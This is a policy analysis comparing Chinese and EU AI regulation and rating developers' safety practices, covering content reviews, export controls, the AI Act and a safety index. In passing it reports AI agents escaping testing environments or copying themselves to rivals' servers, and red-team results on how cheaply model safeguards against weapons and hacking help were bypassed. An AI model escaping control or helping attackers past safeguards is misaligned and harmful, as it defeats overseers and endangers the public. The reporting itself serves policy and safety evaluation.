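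The 2026 rules cover new areas but still emphasise users' wellbeing. Under the rule on human-like chatbots, which covers AI friends and partners, a company must send a safety assessment to its provincial regulator before launch. It must do so again when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, according to Latham & Watkins. The ethics rule requires expert review for certain high-risk work that affects people's behaviour, emotions or health.

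### What a developer does before a public launch

The 2023 rule weighs most heavily on the developers of large models. Sheehan describes what a company must do before it can offer such a model to the public:

1. It screens the data on which it trains the model for forbidden content.
2. It asks the model thousands of questions on sensitive topics, which range from incitement to subvert state power to age discrimination. The model must give "correct" answers to at least 90 percent of them.
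3. It files the service with the CAC and waits for approval.

CAC inspectors also collect information on where the training data came from, how the algorithm works and what safety controls the company uses, according to the trade publication Compliance Week. Specialised teams audit how often a model answers politically sensitive questions acceptably.

A 90 percent pass mark means that a model could get 200 of 2,000 questions wrong and still reach the market. That is tolerable for censorship. Singer and Sheehan suggest this is because a chatbot answers one person at a time, so a stray remark about Tiananmen threatens the party much less than a viral post does. The same pass mark would be far too lax for questions about making a pathogen, where one complete answer to the wrong person could be enough to cause a catastrophe. To cover catastrophic risks, regulators would need a different kind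 of test as well as different questions.

In 2023 the review took several months for some companies, at least as long as the 90-day review that Trump rejected. Others looked at the requirements and moved to industrial uses of AI instead. The wait was probably longest at the start, when officials were new to the technology. Sheehan says that enforcement has since become more streamlined and that the CAC has reportedly shifted towards helping companies comply.

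Companies filed 64 generative AI services with the CAC in 2023 and 238 in 2024, according to Singer and Sheehan, who take the increase as a sign of faster approval. The filing rule took effect only in mid-August 2023, so the first figure covers about four and a half months. The monthly rate rose from about 14 to 20, much less than the totals suggest, and the rise may also reflect more applicants rather than faster approval.

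Beijing makes some demands of its leading developers that aren't in any AI regulation. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, provincial authorities reportedly began to screen investors before they could meet the company's leaders, and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly had to hand in their passports because they might know state secrets. Leading researchers were told to avoid travelling to the United States. These measures protect Chinese technology and don't address model safety, but they are a burden that American developers don't face.

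### What the binding rules leave out

| Subject | Binding duty on developers | Guidance or proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Political and social content | Assessment, testing and filing before public launch | Detailed technical standards |
| Help with biological weapons | No specific duty apparent | Official warnings |
| Help with hacking | No specific duty apparent for services in China | Proposed export ban on technology for generating malicious code |
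| Loss of control | No specific duty apparent | Safety frameworks; guidelines on AI agents |
| Models used only inside a company | Outside the pre-launch review; ethics review may apply | None specific |
| Publishing weights abroad | Registration for some technologies since October 2026 | Final export list still pending |

The pre-launch review covers services offered to the public in mainland China. A developer can train a far more capable model and use it in its own research without taking the content test. As Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* explains, the CAC's December 2025 draft rule on human-like chatbots explicitly excluded both in-house use and products aimed at users overseas. Illinois, by contrast, will require its largest developers to report every few months on the risks of the models they use internally.

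Because of the territorial limit, a Chinese company that sells access to its model in Brazil or Germany, where it competes with American companies, doesn't need to pass the mainland content test for those customers. The review therefore delays Chinese developers mainly in a market that American companies can't freely enter.

#### Weapons and hacking

The security assessment examines how a model handles content and doesn't measure its capabilities. A ban on illegal content may catch some crude requests for help with weapons, but a developer could pass the review with a model as good at finding software flaws as Anthropic's Mythos.

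In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank evaluated coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI. Around the same time, China's official white paper on arms control warned about the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals but didn't address biological, nuclear or cyber misuse. By September 2026 the CAC had also begun to flag the risk of AI-assisted biology, the newsletter reported, but such a warning doesn't require developers to test for the risk.

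Compliance Week points out that Chinese regulators are a small step from testing models for hacking ability or autonomy. They already have a filing system and the power to inspect, so they could add these tests by writing new standards, without a new legal theory. The U.S. Congress would first have to require developers to submit models at all. If Beijing decided that dangerous capabilities mattered as much as dangerous opinions, it could probably require tests sooner than the United States could.

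#### Loss of control

China has come closest to a rule on loss of control in its guidelines for agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The CAC and other bodies issued the guidelines in May 2026, telling developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk and give users the final say over an agent's decisions, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Guidelines carry less force than a regulation, and loss of control can range from an agent deleting the wrong files to the much more serious problem of one copying itself to a rival's servers.

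IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that earlier regulations gave only limited guidance on agents. China also wrote a clause on AI into its Cybersecurity Law in 2025 instead of passing a separate AI act. The clause commits the state to support AI research and strengthen risk monitoring, but sets no specific duties for developers.

TC260 may fill part of the gap. Its report on agent security proposes eight new standards, six of them for the next year or two. The report deals mostly with data leaks, misuse of tools and failures that spread between systems, though it also mentions limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

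#### Publishing weights

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed banning the export of 14 technologies and restricting the export of 26 others. Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters. Officials say the proposal is routine and aimed at no country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). The proposal covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology but exempts access through an online interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

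China's draft export control list would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities. Until the list is final, companies must register specified exports in advance, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Within a week, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas.

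This looks like the first binding Chinese requirement triggered by publishing a model's weights. Its main purpose seems to be to keep valuable technology in Chinese hands. The exemption for online access fits that purpose better than it fits safety, since a hacker can use a hosted model too. But the two aims overlap, because officials who refused to register a model that wrote good malware would be preventing misuse whatever their motive.

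So far the registration hasn't stopped open releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the proposal, and Concordia AI's analysts titled their briefing on the controls "not the end of open weight". But the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, thinks Beijing may introduce "tiered governance" for open-weight models, which would presumably put heavier duties on the more dangerous ones.

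### Frameworks and warnings

Chinese officials address loss of control over AI mostly through voluntary guidance rather than legislation. The main documents are three versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework.

The first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2024 under the CAC's guidance, said that future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes this version as more of a declaration of principles. The second version, published in September 2025, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing loss of control". It also grades systems by their intelligence and scale of use, and recommends circuit breakers under human authority. An expert commentary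 on the CAC's website said the new principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

Even so, the 2025 version kept the party's focus on risks from information content, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls unwavering. On 14 September 2026, the government released a third version that covers the risks of AI agents, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). The same day, the foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's essay on slowing frontier AI development.

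Sixteen Chinese companies also made voluntary safety commitments around the start of 2025, which closely resemble the ones developers from several countries made in Seoul the year before. A few weeks later, a Chinese counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes started work, with government support that Singer and Sheehan consider credible. In July 2026 the authorities began to build a safety benchmark for large models, though *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists data leaks and hallucinations among the concerns the benchmark addresses. In August, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work and announced the delay as its own decision.

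At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping said AI should always remain under human control and that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American institute that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, compiled the memo to show that Beijing is willing to coordinate, so the memo selects encouraging statements.

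*Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, published by DigiChina, a forum of specialists hosted at Stanford, is more cautious. It calls the speech Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically, but doubts that it shows concern about alignment as researchers abroad understand the term. The best hint that he meant flaws in the models themselves is his distinction between risks inherent in AI and risks that follow from its use.

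Policy advisers' priorities also suggest caution. In early 2026 Sheehan asked about a dozen influential figures in Chinese AI policy to rank a list of risks. Misinformation and job losses nearly tied for first, far ahead of everything else, including catastrophic risk. The sample is tiny and predates Mythos and that summer's escapes. But the result is consistent with the state-affiliated think tank's safety report, which gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term.

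Hacking worries officials more, and the threat they describe is mostly American. In September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned that models such as Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. He also called for a comprehensive system to control AI risks, and China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) notes that the technology is outpacing existing law. A government that fears foreign models has more reason to strengthen its defences and its own developers than to restrain those developers.

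A general AI law may eventually make some of this mandatory. Beijing put off plans for one after ChatGPT appeared, when it was anxious to catch up. On 3 November 2026 an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised to speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation and safety standards for every stage of a system's life, according to Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026). The agency is responsible for economic growth, so a law it shapes may be gentler on developers than one written by the CAC alone. Three days later the legislature ratified an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reported. Twenty-nine countries have signed up to the organization, whose stated aim is to help developing countries gain access to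 AI.

### Whether China shows that regulation and speed are compatible

In the best-known argument from this record, Sheehan points out that China largely caught up under the world's heaviest AI rules. He claims only that regulation and competition are compatible, not that the rules caused the catch-up. When the generative AI rule took effect in 2023, the best Chinese models were far behind and looked likely to fall further back. The gap has since narrowed but not closed.

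He also names several things that could explain the result despite the rules. China trains more top AI researchers than any other country, and companies like Alibaba have the engineers and money to build at scale. He thinks capital, talent and compute matter far more than policy, and he credits advantages in capital and compute for the ground that American companies regained over the past year. Chip controls held Chinese developers back less than expected in 2023 and 2024, because the developers had stockpiled chips and Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the controls. The controls may be holding them back now. In November 2026 Tencent said its next model would be late, and an analyst at Counterpoint Research blamed American chip curbs for such delays, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

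The way Beijing makes rules probably helped too. Officials call it "small, fast, flexible". They write narrow rules, revise them often and leave the details to standards that companies help to draft. American legislators can copy some of this, for example by letting CAISI update its tests without a new act of Congress, but not all of it, because the CAC can also relax a rule by enforcing it less.

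The strongest objection to Sheehan's comparison comes from his own work with Singer, which finds that Beijing tightens control over technology when it feels strong and loosens it when it feels behind. Chinese developers caught up during a loosening phase, under a rule that regulators had greatly softened to help them do so. Officials evidently believed that the original draft, from April 2023, would have slowed their companies. The record shows that developers could gain ground under a burdensome rule run by an increasingly helpful regulator, but not what would have happened under the original draft.

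Two further differences make the Chinese case a poor guide to the American one. Chinese developers were behind, and copying the leader let them gain ground despite considerable regulatory burdens. Censorship and regulation also kept the main Western services out of China, so a Chinese company that waited months for approval lost few customers to OpenAI. An American company facing the same delay could lose customers to Chinese models that anyone can download.

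The delays of 2023 partly support the opponents of regulation, because they suggest that a new review system can be slow in its first year, while officials learn the job. Chinese companies that were already more than a year behind the frontier could bear a delay of several months, but a similar delay could erase an American lead of four to seven months in released models. Anthropic's proposed approval system would begin with a shortage of qualified evaluators, so its first year could well be slow too. A smaller system run by people who already test models for CAISI would be less likely to start slowly.

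Nobody knows how fast Chinese developers would have moved without China's rules, but it is hard to believe that the rules slowed them by as much as 20 percent. Over the 40 months from August 2023 to December 2026, that would be a delay of about eight months. Without it, Chinese developers would now be ahead of the Americans, despite having about a tenth of the compute and still learning much from American models. A 5 percent slowdown would be a delay of two months, which is too small to detect in the data because evaluators disagree by more than that about the lag of a single model.

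A loss of two months in 40 would still be about 30 to 50 percent of the present American lead, so China's experience can't show that rules as heavy as its own would be harmless to the leading country. It does count against Speaker Johnson's claim that China will overtake if Washington regulates at all, at least for rules that apply when a company launches a product. The disclosure duties and the 30-day review are much lighter than the rules Chinese companies have worked under since 2023. China's experience provides no evidence about a legislated pause in research, because China has never tried one.

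## Whether European rules would move the frontier, and to whom

European rules can't push the frontier out of Europe, because no European developer is close to it. They could slow European developers or lead foreign companies to withhold products from Europe. Slowing European developers would benefit American ones most. Chinese open-weight developers would gain most if the rules drove American models out of Europe, but that is much less likely.

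### Whom the AI Act binds

*Article 2* of the European Union's AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose model, one able to do many different tasks, on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider does this by offering the model for download or through an online interface, or by using it internally in a way that is essential to a service it sells to others.

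The EU's AI Act gives foreign developers the same duties as European ones when they sell in the EU, so the French developer Mistral would gain nothing by moving abroad as long as it sold to Europeans. If the Act bound only companies based in the EU, OpenAI and Moonshot could sell in Paris without complying, while Mistral would have to comply or move its headquarters to London or California.

The burden of compliance is still unequal, because much of the cost doesn't depend on a company's size. The $25 million a year that Scott Alexander allowed for testing at a large company is 0.25 percent of a $10 billion budget but 2.5 percent of a $1 billion one. A foreign company can also leave the European market and keep its other customers, while a European company that did so would lose its home market.

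### What the Act requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Most must also document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it.

The heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, the threshold that Anthropic proposed for American law. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that the model is not among the most capable, but it has to comply unless the Commission agrees. Article 55 then requires it to:

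- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and misuse.

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the risks as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, hacking, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Open-weight models above the threshold are not exempt, so the duties apply to the strongest Chinese models if their developers offer them in Europe.

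None of these duties requires a company to wait for approval before a launch. In that respect, the Act is more like the American state laws than a pre-release review. Like those laws, it probably delays development by days or weeks.

Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Kroet (2025) reported that about 26 companies were among the first to sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Mistral and the German developers Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs signed too. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying the Code restricts innovation. No large Chinese developer is on the list. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must prove compliance some other way.

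Most leading American developers signed, which is moderate evidence that they can tolerate the rules. They also had an incentive to sign, because the Commission promised signatories a lenient first year.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The lenient year ended on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €30 billion in turnover could be fined up to €900 million, compared with a maximum of $3 million for repeat violations in Illinois. For companies with less than €500 million in turnover, the maximum is €15 million, which is more than 3 percent of their turnover.

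The Commission began using these powers within weeks. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models. On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) describes further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards.

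It is uncertain whether the Act covers a model that breaks out of a testing environment before its release, a question raised in Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). A model still in testing may not be on the market yet, but the Commission says that developers must address risks from a model's development as well as its use.

The Commission also has few people for this work. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, counted 145 staff in the AI Office, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that called projected staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.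 A small office may enforce little, and it could also delay launches if companies start waiting for its answers.

The EU has postponed other parts of the Act. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moves the rules for "high-risk" uses, such as AI in hiring and credit decisions, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to treat this as a broad pause. The amendment did not delay the duties on frontier models, although models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

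### What Europe has to lose

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, so Europe has no lead to cede. It could still lose its one serious challenger, its smaller AI companies and its early access to other countries' models.

The challenger is Mistral, which EU Alternative's *The State of European AI* calls the only European laboratory left with serious funding for general-purpose language models. Aleph Alpha put together a €500 million investment package, but about a year later it stopped competing at the frontier to sell software to businesses. Black Forest Labs makes image models.

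Mistral's models are well behind the frontier. In April, Design for Online's *Mistral Large 3* (2026) ranked that model 159th of 525 for intelligence. That month, Artificial Analysis (2026) judged three Chinese open-weight models comparable to leading closed models, at a sixth to a half of the price, so Mistral must be further behind than the Chinese developers. Mistral Medium 3.5, also from April, narrowed the gap in coding but stayed below the frontier overall.

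Cheaper models suit Mistral's business better. In September, Artificial Analysis gave Mistral Small 4 a score of 11 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at its highest setting, a score of 53. The Mistral model cost $0.02 per task and the OpenAI model cost $3.26. Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* describes the company as a supplier of models that customers can run and control themselves, and reports that it has more than 125 large corporate customers.

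Mistral has far less money than its American rivals. In September it raised €3 billion at a valuation above €21 billion, nearly double that of a year earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). Samsung led the round, and one of the co-leads was a fund of roughly €5 billion that the Commission set up so that European companies would not have to raise money abroad. Mistral calls it the largest equity round any European technology company has completed, but 18 months earlier OpenAI had announced a round of up to $40 billion. Training programmes are expected to cost $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027, so Mistral's whole round would pay for between one and three of them, with little left over.

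The compute gap is just as wide. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in their worldwide dataset and China had 15 percent, which leaves about 10 percent for everyone else, including Europe.

The EU plans to narrow the gap by building AI gigafactories, very large computing centres that the Commission said in 2025 would each hold about 100,000 advanced chips. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in November 2026 that Europe plans seven of them for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested well over $300 billion in 2025, much of it in data centres.

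One gigafactory could train a model above the American threshold of 10^26 operations in about a month if a single developer had all of it, but companies and researchers would presumably share the sites. Frontier training compute also grows four- to fivefold a year, so in two years a run the size of today's largest would be only 4 to 6 percent as large as the leading ones. The plan could give Europe useful capacity without putting a European developer at the frontier.

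### Whether regulation caused the gap

The AI Act came too late to explain Europe's position. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, after American companies had led for years. Investors could have anticipated the Act from 2021, when the Commission proposed it, but that proposal hardly dealt with general-purpose models.

Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but it also lacks an independent frontier developer, since Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Canada and Japan have no frontier developer either. If the Act were the main obstacle, at least one of these countries should have done much better than France.

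Critics of European regulation have better evidence from an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has restricted the use of personal data since May 2018. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies that were more and less exposed to European customers, before and after the law took effect, across 61 countries and 34 industries. Profits fell by 8 percent at exposed companies, a figure critics often cite, and sales fell by 2 percent.

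For a company with a 10 percent profit margin, an 8 percent fall in profits equals 0.8 percent of sales. More importantly, exposure depended on where a company's customers were, so an American company selling to Europeans counted as exposed. The 8 percent therefore measures the cost of serving Europeans and doesn't show that European companies fell behind foreign ones. Large technology companies were largely unaffected, while profits at small ones fell by almost twice the average. A law that treats all companies alike can therefore favour large American ones.

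Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, found that after GDPR took effect, European ventures closed 17.6 percent fewer deals a week and raised 39.6 percent less per deal than expected from the trend among American ventures. The study covered only the first months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would behave.

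Using records from a cloud-computing provider, Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024) found in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* that after the GDPR, European firms stored 26 percent less data than comparable American ones and did 15 percent less processing. The effect was like a 20 percent rise in the price of data, but it raised the firms' overall cost of producing information by only about 4 percent. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store and found that about a third disappeared and the number of new ones fell by half.

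These results transfer poorly to the duties on frontier models, because the GDPR applies to almost every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, while Article 55 applies to a handful of developers. The postponed high-risk rules are closer to the GDPR, since they will also apply to banks and employers that merely use AI.

Data protection law may have weakened European technology, but its estimated effect is also too small to explain most of Europe's lag. Taken together, the two venture-capital estimates imply that it cut funding roughly in half. Mistral's record round was less than a tenth of OpenAI's, so doubling it would still leave a gap of more than fivefold.

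### Capital, energy and market size

A shortage of capital explains more of Europe's lag than regulation does. Mario Draghi's 2024 report to the Commission, *The Future of European Competitiveness*, put the EU's share of the world's venture capital funds at 5 percent, against 52 percent for the United States and 40 percent for China. Draghi also criticises European regulation, and heavy rules may be one reason investors stay away. But the shortage affects every kind of technology, including fields the AI Act doesn't cover.

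Energy prices are a weaker explanation than they first appear. Draghi found that European companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones. A 100-megawatt data centre running constantly uses 876 gigawatt-hours a year, so paying 8 cents more per kilowatt-hour would cost it about €70 million a year. If it held 50,000 chips at €40,000 each, including a share of the building, they would cost €2 billion, or €400 million a year over five years. The more expensive electricity would add about a sixth to that. This is a handicap for companies that run models, but it is small beside a tenfold difference in funding. Slow grid connections may do more harm than prices.

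The EU market has about 450 million people, but a start-up that expands from France to Germany faces another language and another set of tax, employment and company laws. Simplifying those laws might help European developers more than weakening Article 55 would.

According to Draghi's report, close to 30 percent of the start-ups founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion moved their headquarters abroad, the vast majority to the United States. The report links these moves to the search for capital and a larger market. This evidence doesn't suggest that AI developers discouraged by European rules would move to China.

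### Products that companies withheld or changed

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. About 41 of them (11 percent) reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with about 26 (7 percent) for Britain. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so the difference of roughly 15 releases is a crude estimate of how many delays or non-releases EU-specific rules might add, though some of those may have had commercial reasons.

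Well-known cases mostly involve laws other than the AI Act:

| Product | What happened | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023, until OpenAI improved its privacy notices and age checks | Data protection |
| Meta's Llama models that process images | From 2024, licences excluded companies and individuals based in the EU | Meta blamed unpredictable regulation |
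| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Came to the EU in spring 2025, months after the United States | Apple blamed EU competition rules |
| DeepSeek's chatbot | Italy's privacy regulator ordered a block in January 2025 | Data protection |
| Tencent's Hunyuan open-weight models | Licences for several models excluded the EU | Not stated; possibly the AI Act |

OpenAI changed its product and returned within weeks, which suggests that the European market was worth the effort. Meta's exclusion of European developers did more lasting damage, because those who wanted an open-weight model that could process images had to use one from another company, such as Mistral or Alibaba.

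American decisions have also kept models from Europeans, as the June export-control order did with Fable 5. *The cyber sovereignty gap, measured* (Superintelligence, 2026) reported that European institutions lacked access to Mythos and that a Paris laboratory was building an alternative. A European company worried about losing access to the best models has at least as much reason to watch American policy as EU rules.

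### Who would gain

If the rules slowed European developers, the frontier would stay in the United States. Mistral would lose customers, and those who wanted the most capable model would buy from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. American companies also have the most to gain from the fixed costs of regulation. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023) found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15 percent when the GDPR took effect. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, so the market became 17 percent more concentrated, and Google's market share grew relative to its rivals'.

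Customers who chose Mistral to run a model on their own machines might switch to Chinese developers, who make the strongest open-weight models. Those developers could then win much of Mistral's market, even while American companies took most of Europe's spending. Distrust of China would limit this among governments and banks.

Chinese developers would gain more if strict enforcement led American companies to withdraw from Europe, because European users would shift to models whose developers European regulators are least able to supervise. The Commission would have little control over weights that Europeans had already downloaded, and it would struggle to collect a fine from a Chinese developer with no European assets. The rules would therefore mainly bind companies that cooperate.

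Businesses would find that shift harder than hobbyists would. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU from its model's distribution, a company that builds the model into a product for Europeans counts as the provider and takes on the provider's duties. A German software firm using such a model would have to answer for a system it didn't train. European cloud companies that host Chinese models would also be within the Commission's reach. Some of the demand would go to Mistral instead, which is presumably part of why an open letter that Uuk describes argues that full enforcement would benefit European companies.

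A general American withdrawal from Europe looks unlikely. Most of the large American developers signed the Code, and in GovAI's data 89 percent of releases reached the EU without delay. For a withdrawal to happen, the Commission would have to make frequent use of its power to recall models, or demand changes that companies could not make for Europe alone. Even then, Chinese developers would gain European users and revenue but not the technical lead, unless the lost sales were large enough to slow American research.

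## Which developers count as less careful

By most measures that outsiders can check, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take more care than any Chinese developer. But xAI, also American, does worse than two Chinese companies in the broadest comparison, and France's Mistral does worst of all. So whether the lead would pass from American developers to a less careful one depends on which developers lose it and which one takes it.

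### Nine developers compared

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, one of them from Beijing, graded each company on the American university scale, where 4 is an A and 0 is an F. The table gives the overall scores and the scores in four of the six areas.

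| Developer | Country | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 2.66 | B- | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | US | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | US | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | US | 1.32 | C- | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D |
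| xAI | US | 0.65 | D | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

The five American developers average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, a difference of about one grade. Nationality predicts a developer's score, but Anthropic and xAI, both American, are two grades apart, twice the gap between the two countries.

The scores partly measure how much a company publishes. The institute accepts that it often can't tell poor practice from poor transparency, so a company that tests its models privately and publishes nothing about it looks the same as one that doesn't test. Some indicators also suit Western companies better, such as whether a company has signed the EU's Code of Practice or reports to a G7 process. Another indicator is whether a company answered the institute's own survey, which Z.ai did and xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and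 Mistral did not. To reduce the bias, the institute gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation. The reviewers concluded that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect that regulation rather than the companies' own safety leadership.

The index leaves out Moonshot, which makes the strongest Chinese model, and this is a bigger problem for the argument about the lead. The evidence on Moonshot comes from separate, narrower tests of its models.

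### Safety frameworks and the pledges in them

Of the nine developers in the index, only the five American ones have published a safety framework. California has required large developers to publish one since January, so having a framework is weak evidence of a company's own attitude. The contents vary a lot. Reviewers found Anthropic's the most detailed, with defined thresholds, tiers of risk and outside reviews of its risk reports. OpenAI lets its leadership override its safety advisory group. xAI has some thresholds but no procedure linking them to release decisions, so reviewers called them "effectively non-binding".

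The better frameworks have also weakened. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all diluted or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that has begun to erode before governments have a durable replacement. Reviewers found that these developers share a condition that lets a company apply its safeguards less strictly if competitors don't have similar ones.

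This condition matters for the argument about China because it makes American companies' safeguards depend partly on what rivals do. If a Chinese developer with weak safeguards caught up, American companies could relax theirs without breaking their own rules. The state laws wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since they let developers write their own frameworks, including any exceptions. A law that specified the safeguards would prevent it.

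### Tests and safeguards against catastrophic misuse

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test versions of their models that don't refuse requests, so that refusals can't hide a dangerous ability. They also give outside testers access and pay people who find flaws. The reviewers gave all three a C+ for this work, partly because none ran trials to measure how much its flagship model helps a person do serious harm. OpenAI also said external testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F because they offered the reviewers little or nothing to assess.

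Testing for a danger is different from stopping people who want to exploit it. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four American models. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, but those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. Google ranks third in the index despite this result, which shows that a company can write good documents and still sell a poorly protected model.

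Google's newer models do better. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record kept by the safety-testing company Gray Swan, puts the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards on chemical weapons at 5.7 percent for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 12 tries on the Google model and about 50 on the OpenAI one. Neither model's safeguards would stop a patient attacker, although companies that host their own models can also ban accounts that keep trying.

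The main evidence on Moonshot's safeguards concerns hacking. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, its safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or carry out attacks. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best American models succeeded in six or seven of ten attempts, but the evaluators had switched off the safeguards that the public versions have, to measure ability. The test shows that Kimi K3 would help an attacker with a task that Anthropic and OpenAI try to block, but it doesn't compare the safeguards of the two countries' models.

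### Weights that anyone can copy

Outsiders cannot rank the companies on how well they protect their weights from theft. The Future of Life Institute left weight security out of the index because companies rarely disclose it. For a developer that publishes its weights, theft matters only until release, because anyone can then download the model for free.

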